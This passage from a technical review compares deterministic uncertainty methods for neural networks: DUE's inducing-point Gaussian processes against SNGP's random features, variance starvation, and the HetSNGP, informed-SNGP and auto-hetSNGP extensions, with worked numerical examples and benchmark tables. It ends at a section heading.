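Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE) is the closest alternative to SNGP. It also puts a GP on spectrally normalized features and predicts from one forward pass, but it approximates the GP with inducing points instead of random Fourier features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues built it from GPDNN, the 2017 hybrid, and introduced it in 2021 in the paper that illustrated feature collapse in two dimensions. They argue that the uncertainty of a random-feature GP like SNGP's shrinks everywhere as the training set grows, even where there is no data.

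### How an inducing-point GP predicts

An exact GP compares a new input with all N training examples. An inducing-point GP compares it with M pseudo-inputs, where M can be 10 while N is 50,000. DUE places these pseudo-inputs in feature space, so they need not match any real image. The function's values at them, u, are unknown, and the model describes them with a Gaussian q(u) that has mean m and covariance S. Write K for the matrix of kernel values among the inducing points and k\* for the kernel values between the new input and each of them. With a prior mean of zero, the prediction has

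$$\text{mean } k_*^\top K^{-1} m, \qquad \text{variance } \big[k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top K^{-1} k_*\big] + k_*^\top K^{-1} S K^{-1} k_*.$$

The bracketed part is the uncertainty that would remain if the values at the inducing points were known exactly. The last term comes from not knowing those values. More data makes S smaller but does not directly change the bracketed part.

The effect is visible with a single inducing point, a length scale and amplitude of 1, and a learned mean of 2. The last two columns compare a small dataset, which leaves S at 0.1, with a huge one, which reduces it to 0.0001.

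| Distance from the inducing point | Kernel value | Mean | Variance, S = 0.1 | Variance, S = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 1.21 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Three units from the nearest inducing point, the variance stays at its maximum however much data there is. In the second row, an input one unit away keeps a variance of 0.63 even if thousands of training examples lie right beside it, because no inducing point is that close. Adding inducing points there fixes this, and the approximation can match the exact GP if every training input has one.

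Training maximizes the same lower bound on the log marginal likelihood as SV-DKL, which is the expected fit to the labels minus a KL penalty for moving away from the prior. Both distributions in the penalty are Gaussian, so it has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{tr}(K^{-1}S) + m^\top K^{-1} m - M + \log\frac{|K|}{|S|}\right].$$

In the example, the penalty is 2.7 when S is 0.1 and 6.1 when S is 0.0001. With only a handful of examples, the improvement in fit would not offset the extra 3.4, but with a large dataset it easily does, so q(u) narrows only as far as the data justify.

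For classification, each class gets its own GP over a shared set of inducing points. DUE draws 32 samples of the logits, averages their softmax probabilities and uses the entropy of the average as its uncertainty score.

### Training DUE from scratch

GPDNN needed a long pretraining phase and squeezed its features down to 25 dimensions before the GP. DUE needs no pretraining and gives the GP all 640 features of a Wide ResNet. The procedure is short:

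1. Pass 1,000 random training images through the untrained network, group their features into M clusters with k-means, and use the cluster centres as the first inducing points.
2. Set the length scale to the average distance between pairs of those feature vectors.
3. On each batch, apply spectral normalization, evaluate the GP and take one gradient step on the bound. The step updates the network, the inducing points, q(u) and the kernel settings together.

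With step 2, two images at the average distance start with a kernel value of 0.61, so the GP can relate examples to one another from the first batch. With unscaled features of 128 dimensions, as in the earlier example, the starting value could be 10⁻⁵⁶. Step 2 is probably part of why DUE trains without a warm start.

DUE also applies spectral normalization to the batch normalization layers, which SNGP does not. In ordinary Wide ResNets, these layers stretched distances by up to about 12 times. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose a bound of 3, the lowest that kept accuracy. This puts an upper limit on how much the whole network can stretch distances, but not a lower one, because a residual branch with two convolutions and two batch normalization layers can still stretch distances 81-fold, and the theorem needs a factor below 1. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that downsampling breaks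 the bi-Lipschitz condition and that the uncertainty is not guaranteed to be correct.

The constraint matters more in DUE than in SNGP because DUE's bound brings back the penalty that favors deep kernels that draw features together. SNGP trains on ordinary cross-entropy, which doesn't include this penalty.

With ten inducing points, one per class, DUE took 107 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, compared with 103 for a softmax network. A plot of the trained features shows the inducing points among the class clusters, so DUE's variance on CIFAR-10 is closer to a distance from ten class centres than to a distance from the 50,000 training images. Using 50, 100 or 1,000 inducing points left accuracy near 95.5% and NLL between 0.180 and 0.187. Van Amersfoort and colleagues did not report OOD detection for these larger numbers, although representing the training data in more detail might have helped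 there.

### Variance that shrinks where there are no data

The objection to SNGP follows from its precision matrix. For any finite number of random features D, SNGP's output layer is a linear model with D weights per class, and every training example adds to what the model knows about those weights. If the examples keep coming from the same source, the sum grows in proportion to N:

$$\Sigma^{-1} \approx sI + N C, \qquad \text{var}(x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\phi(x)^\top C^{-1} \phi(x) \;\text{ for large } N,$$

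where C is the average contribution of one example. The variance tends to zero at every x, with or without data nearby. The only escape is a direction in which no training example has any component, and the cosine features of varied inputs hardly ever leave one. The component may be tiny, though, and then the variance takes a long time to fall.

In the earlier hundred-point example, every training point had the features (1, 0), so an input at (0, 1) would keep its prior variance however many such points were added. Real examples vary a little, so suppose instead that half the training points have the features (0.995, 0.1) and half have (0.995, −0.1), with a prior precision of 1 and a weight of 1 per example, as in regression.

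| Training points | Variance at (1, 0), familiar | Variance at (0, 1), unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

The unfamiliar input has a kernel value of only ±0.1 with the training points. An RBF kernel is never negative, so a value like −0.1 must be approximation error. Random features produce smaller errors (about 0.03 with 1,024 features) between any two distant inputs. One such error is harmless, but in a linear model every error counts as evidence, and a million of them add up. An exact GP corresponds to infinitely many features, so a finite dataset always barely constrains some directions in feature space.

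van Amersfoort and colleagues showed the effect on a one-dimensional regression problem with two clusters of data and a gap between −3 and 3. With 1,000 training points, SNGP's error band in the gap was wide. With a million, it was as narrow as the band over the data. DUE, with 20 inducing points, had similar bands in the gap both times.

Statisticians knew about the problem before SNGP existed. *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces* (2017) calls it "variance starvation" and illustrates it with 1,000 Fourier features, which gave reasonable confidence bounds for 100 observations and poor ones for 1,000. In *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2020), predictions away from the data had visibly deteriorated with 2,000 features and 1,000 observations. The thesis *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) advises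 against using random features for posteriors, because a good approximation often needs far more features than data points. Another thesis, *Gaussian Processes and Statistical Decision-making in Non-Euclidean Spaces* (2022), calls the term "variance starvation" misleading, since the same shortage of features can also make error bars far too wide. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (September 2026) repeats the warning. By these standards SNGP has far too few features, since it usually has 1,024 for tens of thousands of examples or more.

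Liu and colleagues' claim that SNGP's Laplace approximation is asymptotically exact also relies on the finite number of weights. They cite a theorem under which the posterior concentrates on a single setting of those weights as data accumulate. Because the weights determine the function everywhere, the uncertainty far from the data disappears in the same limit that makes the approximation exact.

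For a classifier, the damage is smaller than the regression plot suggests. In the table, the unfamiliar input has 50 times the variance of the familiar one at 100 points and 99 times at a million, so it still ranks as more uncertain, and tuning the kernel amplitude can restore much of the scale. The weights p(1 − p) in SNGP's papers also slow the shrinkage. If the model gives each training example a probability of 0.999, a million examples count for about as much as a thousand do in the table. The moving average, which Liu and colleagues used for ImageNet, settles at roughly one batch's contribution however large the dataset is, so the variance stops falling. The objection is strongest for the exact sum, which the regression plot used. It also applies to TensorFlow's version when that uses the exact sum, because the code gives every example full weight by default.

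### Returning to the prior

In Liu and colleagues' 2022 one-dimensional test, the inducing-point GP predicted negative values in the gap and at both ends of the range instead of returning to zero. They did not vary the number of training points, so their plot does not address the objection about shrinking variance.

In a zero-mean GP, the formula for the mean rules out this failure at inputs several length scales from every inducing point, because k\* is practically zero there. So the length scale was probably too long, or an inducing point had ended up in the gap, or the model had learned a constant mean other than zero. DUE learns a constant mean for each output. Training is also known to sometimes produce a length scale that is too long. *Variational Fourier features for Gaussian processes* (2016) fitted a record of solar irradiance with 50 inducing points, which were too few to follow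 it, and training settled on a long length scale. Like variance starvation, this makes the model overconfident in gaps.

Each group's toy plot favours its own method. An inducing-point model keeps its uncertainty as data accumulate, but only if training finds a sensible length scale and places the inducing points where the data are.

### Many classes

Liu and colleagues also objected that GPs with inducing points take too much computation for a task like ImageNet. DUE learns a separate M × M covariance matrix for every class. With 1,000 classes and one inducing point per class, M is 1,000, so the matrices contain a billion numbers in total, about 40 times the number of weights in a ResNet-50. SNGP avoids this by sharing one covariance matrix among all classes, and DUE could presumably do the same.

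Later measurements support a milder form of the objection. In *SIKA-GP*, Zhao, Tuo and Tian (2026) timed several inducing-point layers on CIFAR-100. SV-DKL converged poorly unless it started from a pretrained network. When fine-tuned from one, it took 42 seconds per epoch and 13 seconds to process the test images, compared with 9 and 2 seconds for an ordinary ResNet-34. But it was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.087.

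Their own method puts the inducing points on a fixed grid, with 129 positions for each feature, and uses a Laplace kernel, exp(−θ|x − x′|). With that kernel, only 9 of the 129 basis functions are nonzero for any given value. This halved the training time to 20 seconds and brought the ECE to 0.035. On CIFAR-10, accuracy hardly changed between 5 grid points and 1,025, much as in DUE.

To gain this speed, Zhao and colleagues rewrite the inducing-point GP as a linear model with a finite number of weights. This drops the bracketed term from the variance formula, which is the part that more data cannot shrink. That term is small between the points of a dense grid. But they also rescale each feature into the grid's range, so no input can be far from all the inducing points, and the model cannot revert to its prior for distant inputs.

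They also tested on 150 kinds of chatbot request, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The AUROC for detecting out-of-scope requests was 0.841 for SV-DKL and 0.859 for the new method. SNGP had reached 0.969 on this kind of request with the full BERT. The encoders and training differ, so the gap is not a fair measure of the two approximations, but the results are not evidence that inducing points detect unfamiliar text better. None of these experiments tested DUE itself with more than ten classes.

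One method descended from inducing points has been trained on ImageNet, though it is hardly a GP output layer any more. *Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Patane and colleagues, 2025) uses a small matrix of "inducing weights" to represent the weights of a whole network layer. Sampling the small matrix produces the large one. A normalizing flow, which is an invertible network that transforms a Gaussian into other distributions, gives the small matrix a more flexible posterior than q(u). On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, the method stored 5.6 million parameters instead of 11.6 million and raised accuracy from 69.7% to 70.2%, but needed four times as many operations.

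With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, it detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.999, whereas SNGP and ordinary networks score about 0.80 on that pair. Its detection score measures how much of an input's features, multiplied by their gradients, lies outside the space that the inducing weights span, so it needs a backward pass as well as a forward one. Lin and colleagues support the score with a lemma that familiar and unfamiliar inputs separate completely under a certain condition, but they admit that they cannot prove the condition holds. As written, the condition could not guarantee the separation anyway, because it takes a minimum over all inputs of unit length, including familiar ones. A near-perfect AUROC on such similar images needs replication before anyone relies on it, and the comparison includes neither SNGP nor DUE.

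### CIFAR-10 against SVHN

The main comparison of DUE with SNGP uses one detection task. All models are Wide ResNets, and the results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 96.2% | 0.932 | 1× |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 1× |
| DUE, 10 inducing points | 95.6% | 0.958 | 1× |
| SV-DKL with DUE's constraints | 95.7% | 0.959 | 2× |
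| Ensemble of 5 | 96.6% | 0.967 | 5× |

van Amersfoort and colleagues conclude that the theoretically better approximation is also better in practice. The evidence for that is thin. The gap of 0.018 between DUE and SNGP is a little over twice its standard error, and Liu and colleagues' own SNGP reached 0.960 on the same task in 2022, or about 0.98 with the Dempster–Shafer score. Their plain network was better as well, at 0.946. Who trained the model seems to matter about as much as which GP sits on top. On calibration there was nothing between the methods, since DUE's ECE of 0.018 on CIFAR-10 equalled the figure that Liu and colleagues had published for SNGP in 2020.

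A second experiment tests whether the constraint on the features is necessary. Without it, SV-DKL's AUROC was 0.498, no better than guessing, and GPDNN's was 0.876. With it, they reached 0.959 and 0.958. However, the unconstrained models were VGG-19 networks, an older design with no skip connections, and the constrained ones were Wide ResNets. The comparison therefore changes the architecture, skip connections and spectral normalization together, and accuracy also rose by about two percentage points. The paper does not report a Wide ResNet with a GP and no spectral normalization, which would have isolated the effect of the constraint. In Liu and colleagues' 2022 tests, a version of that model with random features detected SVHN as well as SNGP did.

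*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) examined DUE and a related single-pass method, and found that bi-Lipschitz constraints can improve OOD detection by reducing feature collapse. The improvement was not consistent across OOD datasets, and the constraints could make predictions under distribution shift worse.

In August 2026, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues published a better-controlled test in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They built 13 regression datasets from real inputs and simulated targets, so they knew how uncertain a model should be at each point. They retrained eight kinds of network with spectral normalization and, separately, with a strong penalty on large weights, to check whether any regularizer would have the same effect. For the four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single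 network's features, spectral normalization raised the rank correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11. The weight penalty raised it by at most half as much, and ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout did not improve.

In the same benchmark, the correlation with the true uncertainty was 0.38 for ordinary deep kernel learning, which has no constraint, and 0.65 for a version of SNGP that also models varying noise. Wizgall and colleagues point out that the two methods differ in their GP layers as well as in spectral normalization, so we cannot tell from this result which approximation is better. The result shows that a GP on unconstrained features can do badly even on small tabular datasets.

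### Deferring treatment decisions

DUE's most practical test is a regression problem from medicine, in which the model predicts how much a treatment would help a particular person and refers the case to an expert when the prediction is too uncertain. The test uses data on about 750 children from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP). Nobody can observe the same child both with and without treatment, so the benchmark uses simulated outcomes, for which the true effect is known.

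The network takes a child's characteristics as input, and the GP predicts the outcome with and without treatment. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect, and the variance of that difference is its uncertainty. The variance is high if the training data contain no similar treated children or no similar untreated children. DUE used 100 inducing points and a spectral norm bound of 0.95 here.

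van Amersfoort and colleagues deferred the most uncertain 10% of cases and measured the root mean squared error on the rest, over 1,000 random splits of the data. They compared this with deferring 10% at random. In a harder version, the test children differed more from the training children and the expert took half of the cases.

| Method | IHDP, random 10% | IHDP, most uncertain 10% | Shifted IHDP, random 50% | Shifted IHDP, most uncertain 50% |
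|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| Network with Monte Carlo dropout | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| DKLITE, an earlier deep-kernel method | 1.74 | 1.34 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

On the standard version, DUE's uncertainty was a very good guide to where its errors were large. Deferring a tenth of the cases cut the error from 0.91 to 0.48, so that tenth must have carried roughly three-quarters of the total squared error. For the ensemble, the share was about 60%.

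On the shifted version, DUE's lead comes more from its predictions than from its uncertainty. Deferral cut its error by 36%, compared with 32% for the ensemble and 45% for the dropout network, which started with a much higher error. DUE still had the lowest error in every column, and it needs a fifth of the ensemble's training and prediction time.

The experiment did not include SNGP, so it supports GPs on constrained features in general rather than inducing points in particular. With fewer than 500 training examples per split, a random-feature GP with 1,024 features would have been unlikely to underestimate the variance.

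## Adding label noise and class-specific variance, 2021 to 2026

The variance that SNGP and DUE compute is low wherever training data are plentiful, even if the labels there disagree. ImageNet, for example, has about 100 classes of dog breed, many of which people find hard to tell apart, so some of its labels are wrong. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, extended SNGP to cover this second kind of uncertainty. Their model, HetSNGP, adds random noise to the logits, and the size and pattern of the noise depend on the image. ("Het" stands for heteroscedastic, which means that the amount of noise varies from input to input.)

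### Noise inside the softmax

*Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2021), the source of HetSNGP's noise layer, describes the noise model that an ordinary softmax already implies. Adding an independent random number from a standard Gumbel distribution to each logit, then picking the class with the highest total, selects each class with exactly its softmax probability. This noise has the same size for every class and every image, which is too restrictive because a photograph of a dog may leave its breed in doubt but still clearly not show an elephant.

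HetSNGP uses Gaussian noise instead. The score of class c is

$$u_c(x) = \phi(h(x))^\top \beta_c + d_c(x)\,\varepsilon_c + v_c(x)^\top \eta,$$

where ε_c is a standard Gaussian variable for class c alone and η is a vector of R such variables that all classes share. The first term is SNGP's logit, and its uncertainty comes from not knowing β_c exactly. The second adds noise to one class independently of the rest. The third correlates the classes: if v_c points the same way for two classes, their scores rise and fall together, and if it points in opposite ways, one gains when the other loses. Both d_c(x) and v_c(x) are linear functions of the hidden features, and the network learns them from the labels.

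A full noise covariance for ImageNet would need a million numbers per image, but the third term needs only 15,000 with R = 15. For ImageNet-21k, which has 21,843 classes, even the third term is too large, because the layer that computes it would have over 2.2 billion weights. A smaller version learns one matrix for all images and gives each image one multiplier per class. The strength of the shared noise then depends on the image, but its pattern across classes is largely fixed.

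### Castle, palace or tractor

Suppose an image has mean logits of 4 for "castle", 2 for "palace" and 0 for "tractor", and people often confuse the first two. A single variable η adds 2η to the castle logit and subtracts 2η from the palace logit. The table compares the probabilities averaged over η with those from SNGP's formula, with the variance set to 7.3 so that castle gets the same probability in both.

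| Noise | Castle | Palace | Tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| SNGP's formula, one variance for all classes | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Castle and palace pushed in opposite directions | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Castle and palace pushed in the same direction | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

A single variance shared by all three classes lowers confidence by moving every probability towards 1/3, which makes tractor more than five times as likely. Noise that pushes castle and palace in opposite directions moves probability from castle to palace and leaves tractor slightly less likely than before. If the noise instead pushes castle and palace in the same direction, it represents uncertainty about whether the image shows a grand building at all.

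Correlated noise can also change the predicted class, which SNGP's formula cannot do. With mean logits of 1 for castle, 1 for palace and 1.2 for tractor, tractor is the most likely class, with a probability of 0.38. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 that moves the castle and palace logits in opposite directions lowers tractor's probability to 0.11 and raises the other two to 0.44 each.

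Collier and colleagues examined the correlations their network had learned from ImageNet's ordinary labels. Of about half a million class pairs, the ten with the largest average covariances were all easily confused or often found together, such as "screen" and "monitor". The signs of the covariances are harder to interpret. Classes that people mistake for each other should have negative covariance, and for one castle image the covariance between "castle" and "palace" was −1.17. But standard and miniature schnauzers had a positive average covariance.

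Most of the gain came from adding independent noise for each class, which raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-152 from 76.7% to 78.7%. Modeling correlations in the noise between classes raised it further, to 79.3%. Adding the same number of parameters to the ordinary network raised its accuracy by only 0.4 points.

### Training and prediction

During training, HetSNGP holds each β_c at its current estimate and draws many samples of the noise. The model assumes the label is the class with the highest score, but picking that class outright gives no useful gradient, so HetSNGP applies a softmax to the scores divided by a temperature τ. A lower temperature brings the softmax closer to a hard choice but makes the gradients noisier.

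The noise helps by reducing the loss from wrong labels. If a two-class model favours the correct class by a logit gap of 4 but the image is labelled wrongly, the loss without noise is 4.0, which pushes the network to change its mean logits to fit the wrong label. If noise makes the gap equally likely to be 0 or 8, the labelled class has an average probability of 0.25 and the loss falls to 1.4.

This works only if training averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, as Collier and colleagues do. The algorithm printed in the HetSNGP paper averages the logarithms instead, probably by mistake. That would raise the loss in the example to 4.3. The logarithm of a softmax probability is concave in the logits, so noise can never reduce the loss when the logarithms are averaged, and training would remove the noise.

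In the last training epoch, HetSNGP builds SNGP's precision matrices, one for each class instead of a shared covariance. At test time, it runs the network once, repeatedly samples the output weights and the noise, and averages the softmax probabilities. The main experiments used 5,000 samples, but 100 were enough on ImageNet. With five samples, accuracy fell to 70.4% and ECE rose to 0.222. Temperatures from 0.8 to 2 gave similar results, while a temperature of 5 raised ECE to 0.352.

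The noise layer accounts for nearly all of HetSNGP's extra computation. On ImageNet-21k, HetSNGP took 28% longer per image than the plain network at test time, while SNGP was no slower.

### Where HetSNGP beat both of its parts

A synthetic test used three concentric rings of points with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy was 80.4% for a plain network, 84.1% for SNGP, 85.3% for the noise layer alone and 86.6% for HetSNGP. Fortuin and colleagues then compared the same four models on photographs, including ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted images, and ImageNet-A, which contains images chosen because ordinary networks misclassify them.

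| Test | Plain network | Noise layer only | SNGP | HetSNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 80.8% | 80.7% | 79.7% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-100, NLL | 0.794 | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.856 |
| CIFAR-100 corrupted, accuracy | 45.5% | 44.7% | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-100 corrupted, NLL | 2.89 | 3.13 | 2.34 | 2.57 |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 75.9% | 77.1% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet, ECE | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.033 |
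| ImageNet-C, accuracy | 41.9% | 42.4% | 42.0% | 42.8% |
| ImageNet-C, ECE | 0.096 | 0.111 | 0.046 | 0.085 |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

HetSNGP had the highest accuracy on all three sets of shifted images, by small margins. It kept most of the noise layer's gain on clean ImageNet images but lost most of SNGP's calibration. Its ECE was the same as the plain network's on clean ImageNet and nearly twice SNGP's on ImageNet-C. On clean CIFAR-100 images, it had the worst NLL of the four models.

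The OOD detection results are hard to use. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, HetSNGP had an AUROC of 0.499 against CIFAR-10 and 0.525 against Places365, a set of scene photographs. The paper describes this as on par with the best models, but all the models were close to random guessing. Liu and colleagues had reported about 0.80 for plain networks and SNGP with CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, so the measurement may have been faulty.

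After training on the 12.8 million images of ImageNet-21k, HetSNGP reached 80.6% on the 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet, compared with 79.9% for SNGP and 79.6% for the noise layer alone. On ImageNet-C the figures were 61.3%, 60.2% and 59.0%. These models omitted spectral normalization, which Fortuin and colleagues found unnecessary for this vision transformer. The models also used only the mean of the output weights β_c for prediction, because sampling the weights had made them underfit. The gain must therefore come from training with cosine features and label noise together, and is not evidence about the GP's uncertainty.

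An ensemble of four HetSNGP models classified 45.8% of ImageNet-C images correctly, while ensembles of the other three models each classified 44.9% correctly. The HetSNGP ensemble also had the best NLL and ECE on those images. On clean images, an ensemble of models with only the noise layer was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.015 compared with 0.028 for HetSNGP. The paper reports no error bars for the ensembles.

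### A prior from another task

HetSNGP, like SNGP, uses a prior under which every output weight is probably near zero. *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction* (Schlauch, Wirth and Klein, 2024) replaced this prior with one learned from an earlier task. Its model treats predicting a vehicle's path over the next six seconds as a choice among several hundred candidates.

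The first task teaches the model which candidates stay on the road. A map supplies these labels, so they require no observed driving. The second task teaches it which candidate the vehicle actually followed. Write β₁ and Σ₁ for the mean and covariance of the output weights after the first task. Training on the second task adds a penalty to the loss, and the new precision starts from the old one:

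$$\frac{\lambda}{2}(\beta - \beta_1)^\top \Sigma_1^{-1} (\beta - \beta_1), \qquad \Sigma_2^{-1} = \gamma\,\Sigma_1^{-1} + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top.$$

The published loss has a minus sign before the penalty, so minimizing it would favor moving away from β₁. The constant λ sets the prior's strength, and γ, which was 1 in the experiments, can reduce the influence of older tasks.

For a single weight with λ = γ = 1, suppose the first task gives a mean of 2 with a precision of 10, and the new data alone give an estimate of 4 with a precision of 5. The posterior mean is then 2.67 under the informed prior and 3.33 under the usual prior. If the new data have a precision of 500, the two means are 3.96 and 3.99, so the choice of prior hardly matters.

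The old weights are useful only if the features they multiply continue to represent the same things. A second penalty therefore keeps the hidden layers close to the values they had after the first task.

The table shows the NLL on NuScenes, a driving dataset with 415 candidate paths, as the training data shrinks. "Pretrained" means an ordinary network that learned the road task first but had no penalty for forgetting it.

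| Share of training data | Plain network | Pretrained | SNGP | Informed SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.47 | 3.21 | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| 10% | 3.99 | 3.89 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| 3% | 4.53 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 3.90 |
| 1% | 5.23 | 5.52 | 5.48 | 4.40 |

As in the one-weight example, the prior matters most when data are scarce. It improved the predicted probabilities more reliably than the accuracy of the top choice, which fell from 13.4% to 12.6% with 3% of the data. Plain pretraining did just as well on the full training set of Argoverse2, a larger dataset. The prior also helped slightly when a model trained in Boston predicted traffic in Singapore (3.58 to 3.52), but not when a model trained in Singapore predicted traffic in Boston.

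The method trains much faster than the one in the group's earlier *Informed Priors for Knowledge Integration in Trajectory Prediction (2022)*, which approximates a posterior over the whole network. On a tenth of NuScenes, training took 8 hours instead of about 120. However, the two tasks use the same road scenes with different labels, so a scene can contribute to the precision matrix twice. This lowers the variance without adding any new scenes.

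*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) combined the informed prior with HetSNGP. A language model helps turn written traffic rules, such as when to stop, into labels for the first task.

### Learning the prior variances in a particle accelerator

El-Bachir, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction*, kept the prior centred on zero but learned its width during training. Their problem comes from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where particles circle a ring many times and either follow stable paths or are lost, depending on where they start. The dynamic aperture is the extent of the stable region, which depends on the machine's settings. Mapping it requires long simulations, so a classifier that predicts stability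 and estimates its own uncertainty could help researchers choose where to simulate next.

The new model, auto-hetSNGP, has the same three terms as HetSNGP but learns a prior variance for the output weights of each class and for each noise variable:

$$\beta_c \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_{b,c}^2 I), \qquad \varepsilon_c \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_{\varepsilon,c}^2), \qquad \eta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_{\eta,j}^2).$$

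A small variance keeps a class's mean logits near zero, while a large one lets them fit the data more freely. Setting the variance separately for each class could help when some classes are rare or harder to learn.

SNGP tunes its kernel amplitude on held-out data. Auto-hetSNGP uses empirical Bayes, which chooses the variances that maximize the marginal likelihood of the training labels. Write θ for the random quantities (β, ε and η) and ψ for everything else, including the prior variances and the hidden layers. Training maximizes

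$$p(y; \psi) = \int p(y \mid \theta; \psi)\, p(\theta; \psi)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \prod_i p(y_i \mid \theta^{(s)}; \psi),$$

with S = 2,048 draws from the prior. Afterwards it fixes ψ, finds the most probable θ by Newton's method and uses a Laplace approximation around it. Only the architecture and the spectral norm bound still need manual tuning.

The estimate of the integral is fragile because one draw tends to supply almost the whole average, however many draws there are. If two draws differ by 0.1 in their average loss per particle, their products over a batch of 512 differ by a factor of about 10²². Maximizing the marginal likelihood can also make deep kernels overfit, as Ober and colleagues found for regression.

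The accelerator data cannot show the value of class-specific variances because it has only two classes. The probabilities then depend only on the difference between the two logits, whose prior variance depends only on the sum σ²_{b,1} + σ²_{b,2}. Variances of 1 and 9 therefore give the same predictions as 5 and 5. The learned noise variances are also redundant, since the network can get the same effect by rescaling d_c and v_c.

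El-Bachir and colleagues trained on about 1.07 million simulated particles and tested on 132,000. They compared auto-hetSNGP with Monte Carlo dropout and deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which fits a Gaussian to each class's hidden features and treats inputs in sparse regions as uncertain.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.1% | 0.020 | 114 |
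| DDU | 97.0% | 0.016 | 114 |
| Auto-hetSNGP | 96.8% | 0.019 | 39 |

DDU was slightly better on both scores. Auto-hetSNGP needed about a third as many epochs, but an epoch with 2,048 draws may take longer, and the paper gives no training times. Each figure comes from a single run, and the comparison includes neither SNGP nor HetSNGP.

The only comparison of learned variances with HetSNGP uses two noisy circles of points, with 500 test points. Learning the variances raised accuracy from 90.0% to 92.0% when almost no labels were wrong and from 80.0% to 86.4% when about a tenth were, but lowered it from 63.6% to 62.8% when about 30% were. The middle result is promising, but one toy problem is limited evidence of an improvement over HetSNGP.

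### Noise or missing data?

Labels provide evidence only about the probability of each class, so they cannot by themselves show why a model is unsure. In the castle example, opposed noise gave probabilities of 0.67, 0.32 and 0.01. Logits of 4.07, 3.33 and 0 with no noise give the same probabilities, so no label for that image could favour one explanation over the other. Separating the kinds of uncertainty requires assumptions about how each varies between inputs.

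While designing HetSNGP, Fortuin and colleagues found that in the other designs they tried, the GP and the noise network would "compete for the explained uncertainty", and the noise network usually accounted for as much of it as possible. They report that only adding the noise on top of the GP separated the two robustly, but give no measurements. This probably works because the GP's variance plays no part in the training loss. HetSNGP computes that variance afterwards from the positions of the training features, so training does not trade it off against the noise network's variance.

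The separation between label noise and model uncertainty is least reliable far from the training data. The GP's variance levels off at a maximum there, but the standard deviation of the noise is a linear function of the hidden features and can keep growing. If it is 0.1 times a feature that stays near 1 in training, it rises from about 0.1 to 10 when that feature reaches 100. The model would then classify most of its uncertainty as label noise, even though the input is unlike any in the training data.

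Auto-hetSNGP, from 2026, further blurs the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. HetSNGP draws new noise for every example, so more data do not remove it. Auto-hetSNGP uses the same ε and η for all examples and infers their values from the training set. They therefore act like extra weights, and uncertainty about them shrinks with more data, as epistemic uncertainty does. El-Bachir and colleagues call reliably separating the two kinds of uncertainty an open problem and estimate only their total.

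That choice affects their comparison with DDU. On maps of three machine settings, auto-hetSNGP was most uncertain along the edge of the stable region, while DDU was often uncertain well inside one of the regions. They count this against DDU. A measure of ambiguity should be high along the edge, but DDU's score measures how unusual an input's features are, so it need not be high there if the edge is full of training examples.

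Numerical targets give a model more information about noise than class labels do, because the size of each error partly reflects the noise. In the regression benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues, the version of SNGP with varying noise was one of the two best methods at tracking both kinds of uncertainty, but its two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.46.

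## Tests and uses by other groups, 2021 to 2026

Outside groups have reported very different results for SNGP. In a 2026 study of medical images, SNGP detected unfamiliar tissue almost perfectly, while an ordinary network failed. In a larger benchmark from November 2026, SNGP did worse than an ordinary network on all six summary measures.

### Blood cells, brain plaques and heart tissue

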